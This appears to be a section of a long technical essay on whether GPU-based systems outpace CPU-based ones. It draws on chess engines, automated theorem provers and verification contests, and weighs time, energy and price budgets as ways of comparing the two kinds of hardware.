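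Chess networks also need smaller batches than the earlier formula suggests, because they typically apply the same weights to each of the 64 squares. Five positions then use each weight 320 times, which exceeds the H100's machine balance of 295. The delay in launching work on the GPU is another reason to batch positions. In the forum discussion *TCEC S29 division P started*, Matovic (2026) says the engine Leela Chess Zero has to work in batches because of this delay, not because of data copying.

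### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that this kind of search could win at chess. It learned by playing against itself, with 5,000 first-generation TPUs generating the games. Its main opponent was Stockfish 8, then a leading engine, which had no neural network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move.

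| | AlphaZero | Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores | 44 CPU cores |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta search |
| Evaluation | Large convolutional network | Hand-written formula |
| Positions per second | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Games won | 155 | 6 |

The other 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero took 57% of the points while examining a thousandth as many positions.

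AlphaZero's network needs about 1.5 billion multiply-adds, or 3 billion operations, per position. At 60,000 positions per second, that comes to 180 trillion operations per second, about half of the four TPUs' combined peak. The search therefore supplied enough parallel work to keep the accelerators fairly busy. Stockfish's 44 CPU cores had a peak of about 3 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, so they could have evaluated AlphaZero's network only about 1,000 times a second.

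In an earlier match, which DeepMind announced in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Critics objected because Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for its table of results and a fixed minute per move, which prevented it from spending longer on difficult positions. The 2018 match removed both handicaps. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of prepared openings.

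The objection about hardware remained, because both sides had the same time but AlphaZero's TPUs could do more than 100 times as much arithmetic per second at peak, although in a shorter number format. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, but still had about ten times as much arithmetic available. The match showed that a GPU-based design could win under a time limit, as premise 3 assumes, but not which design made better use of a given amount of hardware.

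### NNUE: a neural network for alpha-beta search

CPU-based engines caught up by adopting a neural network from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Yu Nasu described the network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), in 2018. It can be updated efficiently because most of the board stays the same when an alpha-beta search moves from one position to a neighbouring one.

In the early chess version, each input represents a combination such as "White's king is on g1 and a white knight is on f3". There are about 41,000 combinations, but a position activates only one for each piece other than the kings, or about 30 when the board is full. The first layer has 256 outputs. Each input is either on or off, so computing the layer means adding up the weights of the active inputs. Computing it from scratch for a full board takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions.

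Suppose a knight moves from f3 to e5 without capturing anything. One input switches off and another switches on. The engine keeps the previous layer's 256 sums and computes

new sums = old sums − weights for the knight on f3 + weights for the knight on e5.

This takes 2 × 256 = 512 operations, a fifteenth of the work. When the search goes back to try a different move, the engine returns to the stored sums.

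| Type of move | Inputs that change | Additions or subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 2 | 512 |
| Capture | 3 | 768 |
| King move | All, about 30 | 7,680 |

King moves take a lot of computation because every input includes the king's square. The network also keeps a second set of sums based on the other player's king, so a quiet move takes 1,024 operations in total. The two sets feed three small layers, which take about 17,000 multiply-adds. AlphaZero's network uses about 80,000 times as much arithmetic per position.

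NNUE suits a CPU well. A SIMD instruction on an ordinary PC processor can add 16 of these numbers at once, so the 512 operations take 32 instructions, and the weights have only 8 or 16 bits each. A GPU would be a poor choice for a single position. *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* (2024) reports that Stockfish examined 10 million positions per second using 14 threads on a laptop. Each thread spent 1.4 microseconds on a position, including the search, while just launching a GPU kernel takes more than 2 microseconds.

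Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE in August 2020. In their test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network scored 63% against the version without it, a gain of about 90 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. By 2024 the developers had widened the first layer to 3,072 outputs, which raised the number of operations for a quiet move to 6,144 for each set of sums.

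CPU engines also benefit from GPUs, because developers use GPUs to train the engines' networks. Much of Stockfish's training data since 2021 has come from Leela Chess Zero, whose large network has evaluated billions of positions on GPUs. A CPU-based system can therefore gain from faster accelerators without running on one, which is a further objection to the "only if" in premise 2.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

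Volunteers started Leela Chess Zero in 2018 to reproduce AlphaZero's results in an open-source program. Leela runs its network on GPUs and has competed with Stockfish ever since, mostly in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). The two have met in 13 of TCEC's 100-game finals. The table combines the results listed in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* with the scores of two finals that Leela won, which Uri Blass gives in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

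| Season | Year it ended | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2019 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 19 | 2020 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | 2021 | 53 | 47 |
| 21 | 2021 | 56 | 44 |
| 23 | 2022 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 | 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 26 | 2024 | 57 | 43 |
| 27 | 2025 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

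Leela won two of the first three finals and has lost every one since. If faster accelerators were enough to put GPU-based systems ahead, it should have gained ground over these years.

NNUE cannot be the whole explanation. Stockfish won Season 18 shortly before it had a network, and after it got one, its score in the next final rose by only one point. A gain of 90 Elo points in fast games against an earlier version of the same program evidently doesn't carry over in full to long games against a different kind of engine. Leela was also improving at the same time.

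Recent scores also look more lopsided partly because the organisers now start games from less balanced positions to avoid draws. Season 14 had 81 draws, while Season 28 had 43. A small difference in strength therefore now produces a larger difference in points.

Leela has done better in other events. It beat Stockfish by 106 to 94 in a Chess.com final in 2020 (Doggers, 2020, *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*). More recently, it finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in a shorter event with many participants (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*). The two drew their match there, but Stockfish dropped more points against weaker engines.

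Leela did not reach the final of the 2026 championship, Season 29. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the standings after the qualifying division, in which each engine played 56 games. Stockfish had 35 points, Reckless 34 and Leela 31. Reckless, a CPU-based engine, had finished 22nd in a TCEC event the year before. Stockfish then won the final 59 to 41, for its twelfth title in a row.

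However, Jouni, a regular poster on the forum, notes that Leela scored 50% against the champion, Stockfish, in the qualifying division. They played only eight games there, so the result is weak evidence of which engine is stronger.

### Championship hardware

The Top Chess Engine Championship runs CPU-based and GPU-based engines on separate machines. Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025) describes an upgrade to both machines in May 2025.

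| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2 NVIDIA A100s | 8 NVIDIA RTX 5090s |
| GPU power | About 500 watts | About 3,600 watts |
| CPUs | 2 Intel Xeon 6230Rs, 52 cores | 2 AMD EPYC 9754s, 256 cores |
| Estimated CPU benchmark score | 80,000 | 360,000 to 400,000 |

The same GPUs seem to have been in use in early 2026. Jouni complains in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* (2026) that Leela needs eight RTX 5090s costing about €20,000, and claims that a €500 processor would give Stockfish the same strength.

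The upgrade sped up the GPUs and CPUs by roughly similar factors. The new GPUs' published peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic is three to five times that of the old ones, depending on the precision used for the running sums. The CPU benchmark score rose about 4.5 to 5 times. Leela scored 41.5 in the last final before the upgrade and 42.5 in the first one after it, a difference that could easily be chance.

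Results are very different on smaller hardware. Ed Schröder, a chess programmer who posts as Rebel, reported that Leela took 52.6% of the points against Stockfish 17.1 in a forum test from November 2025 (Rebel, 2025, *Further testing Leela-0.32*). But Leela had a whole GPU while Stockfish had about one CPU core, and Jouni replied that Leela would have "zero chance" against 16 cores. Schröder also found that testing Leela took 16 times as long as testing the CPU engines, because the computer had only one GPU.

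In the laptop tests, Stockfish 15.1 ran on seven cores and Leela on an RTX 3060. The tester gave Stockfish half as much time as Leela because the laptop's CPU was faster, relative to its GPU, than those of the TCEC machines. The best of 25 Leela versions scored 48%. A tester can produce almost any result by choosing the two chips, so some have proposed fixed rules for matching them, such as the "Leela ratio" covered in the next section.

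### Why Leela did not pull ahead

Leela also improved substantially without faster hardware. In the laptop tests, networks from several TCEC seasons played on the same GPU with the same time. The network from the Season 18 final in 2020 scored 31.9% against Stockfish 15.1, and the one from the Season 25 final in 2023 scored 47.0%. That is a gain of about 110 Elo points, although the program around the network had also changed slightly. Stockfish's developers improved it enough in the same period to stay ahead.

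Extra hardware also seems to add little playing strength at this level. In *Lzero is number 5. engine?*, forum member Jouni estimates that Leela runs ten times faster at TCEC than in Chess.com's championship, where it was about fifth. Jouni also estimates the difference between 128 and 256 CPU cores at 1 or 2 Elo points. These are only one person's estimates, but the even results before and after the 2025 upgrade are consistent with them.

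One reason may be that the best engines play almost perfectly. Sadmine and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela on endgames with three to five pieces, where a database gives the correct result for every position. Without any search, Stockfish's network picked a move that gave up the win in 1.47% of winning positions, compared with 1.32% for Leela's. In drawn positions, the error rates were 1.67% and 1.07%. A little search reduced both engines' errors and narrowed the gap between them. The test is only suggestive, because simple endgames are a small part of chess and the engines ran at settings well below their full strength.

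If there is little left to gain in chess, it is a poor test of the effects of faster GPUs, because even a much better player would still draw most games from a level start. Go, by contrast, has a larger board and more legal moves, and nobody has found a small, fast network that evaluates its positions well enough for alpha-beta search. The strongest Go programs all run large networks on GPUs.

The chess results therefore refute the strongest version of the growth argument, in which the system that uses more parallel arithmetic eventually wins. The CPU-based engine stayed ahead with a network a tiny fraction of the size of its rival's, designed around the CPU and the search. But the results don't show that this approach would work for problems where updating the evaluation takes a lot of computation.

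### Theorem provers: when the network is too slow

An automatic theorem prover faces a harder version of the same problem, since it can generate an unlimited number of new statements. Both of the following projects modified the prover E, which assumes that the theorem is false and looks for a contradiction. E represents statements as clauses of the form "this or that or not the other". At each step it selects one unprocessed clause, combines it with all the clauses already processed, and adds the results to the unprocessed set. That set grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so success depends on selecting the right clauses.

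*Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (Loos, Irving and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use a deep neural network for this selection. The network estimated how likely each clause was to appear in the final proof. It ran on a CPU, and evaluating one clause took as long as hundreds or thousands of the prover's steps.

The network did poorly when it made every selection. Alternating between the network and E's ordinary rules helped on easy theorems, but not on the 25,361 theorems that no automatic prover had proved. When a second network preselected the relevant facts, E proved 458 of these theorems with its ordinary rules alone and 383 when it alternated between those rules and the first network.

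Loos and colleagues solved this by switching methods partway. The prover alternated between the network and its own rules for the first 20 minutes, then used only its own rules for the last 10. The first phase often processed 1% as many clauses as an ordinary search, but it gave the faster second phase a better starting point. The best version, which used two different preselection networks, proved 1,101 of the hard theorems, compared with 674 for E's ordinary rules.

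The most accurate network correctly classified 81.5% of clauses in a balanced test and helped to prove 997 hard theorems. A simpler, faster network classified 80.3% correctly but helped to prove 1,101. Loos and colleagues expected specialised hardware to make accuracy matter more than speed.

### ENIGMA's GPU server

Goertzel, Chvalovský and colleagues later tested that prediction in *Fast and Slow Enigmas and Parental Guidance* (2021), which extended ENIGMA, a version of E that learns from earlier proofs which clauses to select. Its neural network processes up to 256 new clauses together, along with 768 that the prover has already selected, so each request contains a lot of parallel work.

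A single prover still makes too few requests to keep a GPU busy. Goertzel and colleagues therefore ran up to 160 provers on different problems and sent all their requests to one server program with four GPUs. The server collected requests in batches of eight, waiting a hundredth of a second if there were fewer. This works well for someone with thousands of theorems to prove, but someone with only one could not fill the batches this way.

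They compared this version with one that ran the same network on CPUs, using two sets of 2,896 problems.

| | CPU version | CPU version, double time | GPU version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU time limit per problem | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Solved, first set | 1,311 | 1,380 | 1,511 |
| Solved, second set | 1,301 | 1,371 | 1,529 |

The GPU version solved only 9.5% and 11.5% more problems than the CPU version with double the time, even though it generated 3.8 times as many clauses on problems that neither solved.

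Goertzel and colleagues found it awkward to compare the CPU and GPU versions because a CPU time limit does not count the time a prover spends waiting for the GPU server. They gave the CPU version twice the limit to make the total running times roughly equal, and they ran more provers at once in the GPU version to keep the CPUs busy during the waits. The full CPU run then took 27.5 minutes and the GPU run took 34, so the GPU version had about a quarter more elapsed time, as well as four extra chips.

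The choice of hardware also changed which method looked best. ENIGMA can use decision trees instead of a neural network, and these suit a CPU because they make a series of simple yes-or-no tests. The next table gives results on the second set with 30 seconds of CPU time.

| Method of selecting clauses | Hardware for the learned model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| E's ordinary rules | None | 1,020 |
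| Neural network | CPU | 1,301 |
| Decision trees | CPU | 1,390 |
| Neural network | GPU | 1,529 |
| Decision trees with a filter on parent clauses | CPU | 1,553 |
| Decision trees discard clauses, neural network ranks the rest | Both | 1,602 |
| All of these learned methods combined | Both | 1,632 |

On a CPU, the decision trees beat the neural network. Moving the network to GPUs put it ahead, as Loos and colleagues had predicted. The CPU method then regained a slight lead with the addition of a filter, which sets a new clause aside without evaluating it if the pair of clauses that produced it seems unpromising. The best result came from using both chips, with fast CPU methods reducing the number of clauses that the GPU had to evaluate.

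Goertzel and colleagues also argue more broadly for fast methods, because provers like ENIGMA improve by learning from the proofs they find. A prover whose predictor is 100 times slower but only slightly better will find fewer proofs in the same time, so its next version has less to learn from. The researchers argue that a weaker model with much more data often ends up performing better. Training time also matters, and their decision trees took 27 minutes to train on 30 CPUs, while the network took 15 hours on a V100 GPU.

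### Language models that write proofs

In much of the recent work, by contrast, a language model on a GPU proposes proof steps, and a proof checker such as Lean tests them on a CPU. Each step is an instruction, called a tactic, that transforms the statements still to be proved. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so the model's guesses don't have to be reliable.

Some of these systems search one step at a time. The model proposes several tactics, Lean runs them, and the program chooses which of the resulting states to explore next. This process is sequential, like a chess search, although the program can request many tactics at once and work on many theorems in parallel. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, was trained with a version of AlphaZero's method adapted to Lean.

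Other systems have the model write a whole proof and check it only at the end. The attempts are independent, so a GPU can generate dozens of them in a batch, which is much harder when the model works one tactic at a time. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-proof models often outperform step-by-step ones, but attributes this to difficulties in training the step-by-step models, not to hardware.

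Making more independent attempts at a proof brings diminishing returns, because each attempt uses no information from the failed ones. Olejniczak and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model with 7 billion weights, solved 61.7% of a standard set of competition problems with eight attempts per problem and 66.8% with 64. Dividing the 64 attempts among eight equivalent wordings of each problem, which takes little extra computing, raised the figure to 68.8%. Some theorems that the model had failed to prove in 64 attempts became easy once reworded.

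Checking the proofs takes a lot of CPU time. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few papers to report the split between CPU and GPU time. Its system, which searches one tactic at a time, used about 11 CPU days for every GPU day. The whole project took 21,364 CPU days, which implies roughly 1,900 GPU days.

This ratio doesn't mean that the CPUs did most of the computing. If each CPU in the count is a single core, an ordinary GPU server has about 11 per GPU. Wu and colleagues also worked with a fixed number of each chip, so the ratio partly reflects their machines. Newer models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a proof probably spend a larger share of their time on the GPU, since Lean checks only the proof.

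By Amdahl's law, the share of work done on the CPU still limits how much these systems gain from faster GPUs alone. But proof checks are independent, so developers can speed up proof checking by adding cores, even though single-thread speed is growing slowly.

Adding GPUs or CPUs may not help much. Wu and colleagues' system solved 17% of the problems it attempted and spent 98.5% of its CPU time on the ones it never solved.

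## Comparing CPU and GPU systems by energy instead of time

Premise 3 of the growth argument is that people usually compare systems under a time limit. Systems given the same time can use very different amounts of resources if they run on different kinds of chip. According to the figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues given earlier, NVIDIA's B300 GPU draws 2.2 to 3.1 times the power of a top CPU and costs almost five times as much.

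These ratios are rough because the researchers estimated the power and price of one B300 from the figures for a multi-GPU version. They also compared only the chips, but a GPU needs a CPU to run it. A GPU machine that contains the same CPU as the CPU-only machine, and keeps it busy, draws 3.2 to 4.1 times as much power in total.

### Equal time, energy, power or price

Suppose that a GPU-based system does four times as much work per second as a CPU-based one, draws three times the power and costs five times as much. If the organisers give both systems the same time or the same energy, the GPU-based system does more work. If they instead give both the same hardware budget and the same time, the CPU-based system does more.

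| Rule | What both sides get | Work done by the GPU-based system for each unit its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | The same seconds | 4 |
| Equal energy | The same joules | 1.3 |
| Equal power | The same watts and seconds | 1.3, if the rival can use three CPUs at once |
| Equal price | Hardware of the same price, and the same seconds | 0.8, if the rival can use five CPUs at once |
| Conversion rate | Hardware that gives the two systems speeds in a fixed ratio | Whatever ratio the organisers choose |

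The GPU-based system does more work under a time limit and less under a price limit, with no change to either program.

The choice between equal energy and equal power matters for sequential programs, although the two look the same in the table. At equal power, the CPU system can run three chips for the same time as the GPU system. At equal energy, it can instead run one chip for three times as long, which suits a program that follows one long chain of steps, because such a program can use the extra time but not the two extra chips.

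Chess programmers have argued about these rules since Leela appeared. In a 2018 forum post, *A more interesting question about GPU verses CPU*, Corbit proposed comparing engines by Elo per dollar. Daniel Shawul preferred to count floating-point operations because he wanted to compare algorithms, not prices. He estimated that two gaming GPUs had 22 times the arithmetic speed of a 44-core machine but that Leela still couldn't match Stockfish, so he judged Stockfish's evaluation much more efficient.

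H. G. Muller replied that counting arithmetic operations was an arbitrary choice. He argued that Stockfish would be no match for Leela if both executed the same number of branches per second. Without an objective way to pick the measure, he wrote, "you can make the comparison come out any way you want".

The best argument for energy came from a member called syzygy, who pointed out that Stockfish at that time used almost no floating-point operations, so counting them doesn't measure how much work it did. Branches, additions and memory fetches all use energy, so joules can measure programs that do different kinds of work. He also preferred energy to price because hardware prices depend more on the market than on the technology.

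### A budget of 10,000 joules per move

If each move is limited to 10,000 joules, a machine that draws 300 watts gets 33 seconds and one that draws 1,000 watts gets 10 seconds. The second machine has to work 3.3 times as fast to do the same work. If the limit were 33 seconds per move instead, it would use 33,000 joules.

The same calculation works for real chess matches, using the chips' rated power. In AlphaZero's 2018 match against Stockfish, each side had 44 CPU cores, probably two chips of about 145 watts each, and AlphaZero also had four TPUs. A member of Corbit's thread gives Google's figure for a TPU as 75 watts. AlphaZero therefore drew about 590 watts and Stockfish about 290, a much smaller gap than the one in peak arithmetic. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and therefore about a fifth of its energy, so on these figures its victory did not depend on using more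 electricity.

Results from the Top Chess Engine Championship suggest the opposite. Since the upgrade in May 2025, Leela's GPUs have drawn about 3,600 watts, while AMD rates Stockfish's two CPUs at 360 watts each. Leela therefore uses at least five times as much power, up from about 1.7 times before the upgrade, and has still been losing. If the engines had been given equal energy instead of equal time, Stockfish could have searched for several times as long as Leela and would probably have won by more.

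An energy budget can therefore help either CPU or GPU systems. AlphaZero's TPUs were unusually energy-efficient for their time, whereas Leela's current machine uses eight gaming cards tuned for speed.

### The Leela ratio

Testers have also tried to match hardware by converting one engine's speed into the other's. The programmer Dietrich Kappe devised the "Leela ratio" when enthusiasts were posting results of Leela on a strong GPU crushing Stockfish on a single CPU. He set the ratio to 1 at the relative speeds of AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 in DeepMind's match. With the speeds reported in 2018, the formula would be

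Leela ratio = 1,000 × Leela's positions per second ÷ Stockfish's positions per second.

If Leela examines 20,000 positions per second and Stockfish examines 10 million, the ratio is 2, and Leela's hardware is supposedly twice as strong as it should be for a balanced match.

In the forum thread *Usefulness of "Leela ratio"*, corres (2019) asked whether the ratio was useful, and the replies were mostly sceptical. One tester accepted any ratio from 0.7 to 1.3. Kai Laskos warned that the same computer gives a lower ratio in one-minute games than in one-hour games. Andrew Grant thought the ratio helped describe a test but was no use for deciding what is balanced. Kappe himself called it "naive and outdated", but insisted that testers needed some way to compare a GPU with a CPU.

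The ratio takes the AlphaZero match as its standard of fairness, although people disagreed about the hardware in that match. It also mixes up hardware and software. If Stockfish's developers adopt a slower but more accurate evaluation, Stockfish examines fewer positions per second and the ratio rises, as if Leela were running on a faster GPU. A larger network for Leela lowers the ratio. An energy budget avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what either program counts as a position.

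Another member of the thread suggested comparing the total cost of two computers, one with a cheap CPU and an expensive GPU and the other with the reverse. He accepted that the result would vary with prices and by country.

### Equal prices in a verification contest

VNN-COMP, a research contest for programs that verify neural networks, has used an equal-price rule for several years. A typical task is to prove that no small change to an image, up to a stated size, can make a network classify it differently, or to find a change that does.

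In the first contest, in 2020, teams used their own machines, with anything from 4 to 40 CPUs, so nobody could compare the results. The organisers then moved everything to rented Amazon servers of equal cost. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the price of the main options in 2022 as about three dollars an hour. The 2026 contest offered the same three:

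| Amazon server | Virtual CPUs | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | NVIDIA A10G |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | NVIDIA V100 |

Choosing the A10G therefore costs a team half of its CPU capacity, and choosing the V100 costs it seven-eighths.

Each correct answer within the time limit earns 10 points and each wrong answer loses 150, with no bonus for speed. The organisers measure each tool's startup time and allow for it, because a program may need several seconds to get access to the GPU.

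Teams have moved steadily to GPUs under this rule. All of them used only CPUs in 2020, but by 2022 the top three all chose a server with a GPU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools. Ten of them, including the top eight, used the A10G server, while the three CPU-only tools came 9th, 11th and 12th. No team chose the V100 server, which has eight virtual CPUs.

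This is some of the best evidence that GPU-based systems can win without a more expensive machine. Brix and colleagues attribute the shift partly to branch and bound, a method that splits a hard problem into easier subproblems until it can solve each one. The subproblems can run in parallel, so branch and bound fills batches much more easily than alpha-beta search does.

The result has other possible explanations. The total score favours tools that can handle every type of problem, which takes a lot of development work, and the best-staffed teams may have preferred GPUs. The winning tools could also use 32 virtual CPUs. The choice of servers hasn't changed since 2022, so the later contests show the effect of developers adapting their software to the same GPUs, not the effect of faster GPUs.

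Comparing systems at equal price is very different from comparing them at equal energy. Renting one of these servers for 33 seconds at three dollars an hour costs 2.8 cents, while 10,000 joules of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about 0.04 cents. Much of the rent pays for the chips themselves. The price of hardware therefore matters more than energy to a developer who wants to save money. Energy matters most where power is scarce, such as on a phone or in a data centre that has reached the limit of its grid connection.

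### Contests and benchmarks that count energy

The Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge, which began in 2015, was an early AI contest about energy. Entrants had ten minutes to classify a large set of images, with a cap on the power they could draw. *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016) explains that the organisers needed both limits because, with only a power cap, an entrant could comply by slowing the machine down. Together, the power cap and the time limit set a maximum number of joules.

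The score was accuracy divided by energy in watt-hours. *2018 Low-Power Image Recognition Challenge* (2018) lists the winners:

| Winner | Accuracy | Energy (watt-hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.030 | 1.63 | 0.018 |
| 2016 | 0.035 | 0.79 | 0.044 |
| 2017 | 0.248 | 2.08 | 0.119 |
| 2018, NVIDIA TX2 board required | 0.390 | 1.54 | 0.253 |
| 2018, any hardware | 0.183 | 0.41 | 0.445 |

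The best score rose 24-fold in three years. If chips improved by 55% a year, the rate at which 16-bit arithmetic per watt has grown on the top datacenter GPUs, they would account for a factor of 3.7. Most of the rest presumably came from better networks and software, or from entrants choosing more suitable chips.

Ranking systems by accuracy divided by energy can favour an inaccurate system that uses little energy. *Low-Power Computer Vision* (2019) reports that the winner of the 2018 track that allowed any hardware had an accuracy of 0.183, while one of the two runners-up reached 0.375 but used 2.3 times as much energy. That runner-up would have won if entries had been ranked by accuracy within a budget of one watt-hour. Such a ranking shows which system does best with a given amount of electricity, which is usually closer to what a user wants to know.

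Another track in 2018 limited entries to 30 milliseconds per image, but every entry ran on one core of the same model of phone. A time limit is much less of a problem when everyone uses the same chip. The contest continues as the Low-Power Computer Vision Challenge, and the Workshop on Efficient Deep Learning for Computer Vision (2026) lists execution time and energy alongside accuracy among its concerns. Qualcomm's *What 1,661 AI model submissions taught us about Edge AI* (2026) reports that every model in that year's contest had to run through the company's AI Hub before the organisers would score it. Such a contest tests models well, but its results can't show whether a different kind of chip would have done better.

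The Green500 ranks supercomputers by FLOP/s per watt on Linpack, a program that solves large systems of linear equations. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, or about 30% a year. This is slower than the 55% for GPU arithmetic, partly because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which chipmakers have stopped favouring. Linpack is also ideal for accelerators, so a high rank does not indicate how well a machine would run a theorem prover.

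MLPerf, a widely used set of AI hardware benchmarks, has an optional test that measures the whole machine's power use while it runs the ordinary speed test. For language models, some researchers have since 2025 used "intelligence per watt", which is accuracy divided by power. Unless speed is fixed or joules per question are also counted, this ratio can make a slower machine look more efficient than it is, a flaw that the organisers of the image contest avoided.

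In software verification, energy is still mostly recorded rather than used to compare programs. Under the rules of the main contest, SV-COMP, each program gets 15 minutes of CPU time, added up over four processing units, and 15 gigabytes of memory (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Programs are ranked by points, with CPU time as the tie-breaker. They all run on the same model of Intel CPU, so the organisers need an energy rule less than they would with mixed hardware.

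Beyer and Wendler (2020), in *CPU Energy Meter*, suggest that researchers keep comparing CPU time because it is easier to measure than energy. They wrote a small tool that reads the energy counters inside Intel CPUs and built it into BenchExec, the software that SV-COMP uses to run its tests. BenchExec users can now record energy as well as time.

### What measurements have found

Baronett, Lyra and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Streaming Instability*, used seven programs to run the same simulation of dust gathering into clumps in the gas around a young star. The grids had 512 by 512 and 1,024 by 1,024 points. Running on a GPU was at least two to three times as energy-efficient as running on CPUs, and GPU performance held up better on the larger grid. Simulations like this have plenty of parallel work but usually do little arithmetic for each number they fetch, so they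 are more like a neural network running small batches than one running large batches.

Published specifications suggest a much wider range. Sturt and Kozik (2025), in *Exploiting Parallelism for Fast Feynman Diagrammatics*, compared the peak speeds per watt of an AMD server CPU and an NVIDIA H100:

| Chip and number format | Peak speed per watt (trillion FLOP/s) | Relative to the CPU |
|---|---|---|
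| AMD EPYC 9654, 64-bit | 0.024 | 1× |
| NVIDIA H100 NVL, 64-bit | 0.15 | 6× |
| NVIDIA H100 NVL, 8-bit | 8.35 | about 350× |

The factor of 350 compares 8-bit arithmetic on the GPU with 64-bit arithmetic on the CPU, and it seems to include the doubling that NVIDIA applies for sparsity. The factor applies only to programs that can use very low-precision numbers and keep the tensor cores fully busy. For most other programs, the factor of two to three that Baronett and colleagues measured is a better starting estimate.

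Sturt and Kozik also show how much software matters. Their physics program ran about 1,000 times as fast on an H100 as an earlier program did on a CPU. But rearranging the data in memory had already made the CPU version about five times faster. Comparing the GPU with the old CPU program would have overstated the CPU's energy use roughly fivefold.

On a single chip, energy use often closely follows running time. In *Stockfish energy consumption analysis*, Arntzenius, Hagen and Straver had successive versions of Stockfish search a fixed number of positions on one laptop, and found that energy was almost perfectly correlated with running time. Beyer and Wendler, however, found that the energy used by software verifiers did not always follow CPU time.

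These findings are compatible. CPU time adds up the seconds each core is busy, so four cores working for one second count the same as one core working for four. Suppose a machine draws 40 watts when idle and another 15 watts for each busy core. Four busy cores use 100 joules in one second, while one busy core uses 220 joules in four seconds because the machine stays on longer. Stockfish puts a roughly constant load on the laptop, so its energy use closely tracks elapsed time.

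A time limit is therefore a fair substitute for an energy budget when all the systems run on the same chip and keep it equally busy. The comparison of ENIGMA's CPU and GPU versions met neither condition.

### Five more years of growth

The next table projects the growth rates from the earlier section over five years. Bandwidth on the top GPUs grew 29.6% a year and power grew 8.6%, so the table assumes 19% annual growth in bandwidth per watt. The CPU bandwidth rate comes from AMD's flagship server chips of 2021 and 2025, which AMD rated at 280 and 500 watts. Their bandwidth per watt grew about 12% a year.

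| Work | Gain under a time limit | Gain under an energy budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPU, large batches (16-bit arithmetic) | 14× | 9× |
| GPU, one input at a time (memory bandwidth) | 3.7× | 2.4× |
| CPU, all cores busy (server benchmarks) | 4× to 5× | up to 4× |
| CPU, limited by memory bandwidth | 3.6× | 1.8× |

A task that takes 10,000 joules today would take about 1,100 joules on a GPU in five years if it fits into large batches, and about 4,100 if it doesn't. On a CPU with all its cores busy, it would take at least 2,500.

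On work that is easy to batch, GPU-based systems with large batches would pull further ahead of CPU-based ones under either a time limit or an energy budget. Their lead would grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5 under a time limit and about 2.3 under an energy budget. Switching to energy would cut their initial lead by a factor of two or three, but it would do much less to slow the lead's growth.

When work is hard to batch, comparing systems by energy instead of time can change which one the trend favours. On an energy budget, a GPU that processes one input at a time would gain 2.4-fold, while a CPU with enough work for all its cores would gain fourfold. A search program like Stockfish could therefore gain ground on a system whose GPU is mostly waiting for memory. But if the CPU runs the same neural network on one input at a time, it also waits for memory, and the GPU gains slightly more.

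The projection's reliability depends on the growth rates it assumes. If 16-bit arithmetic grew by only 33% a year, as it did from the B200 to Rubin, while power kept growing at 8.6% a year, efficiency would rise 2.8-fold in five years, and even batched systems would improve more slowly than the best-case CPU. Single-threaded programs fit none of the rows and would gain the least.

### Batch size, clock speed and idle power

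One objection to an energy budget is that no program uses a fixed number of joules. In the earlier H100 example, batching cut the energy per result more than 200-fold. A GPU will therefore look far worse in a contest that sets one problem at a time than in one that sets hundreds at once. The sensible choice is whichever format more closely resembles how people will use the system. Time limits have the same weakness, though it is less visible.

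Shared servers make the problem worse, because when a language model answers many users at once, the energy used for one answer depends on how many others are connected. Dividing the server's energy equally among its users is simple, but a system can then exceed its energy budget just because fewer people are using it.

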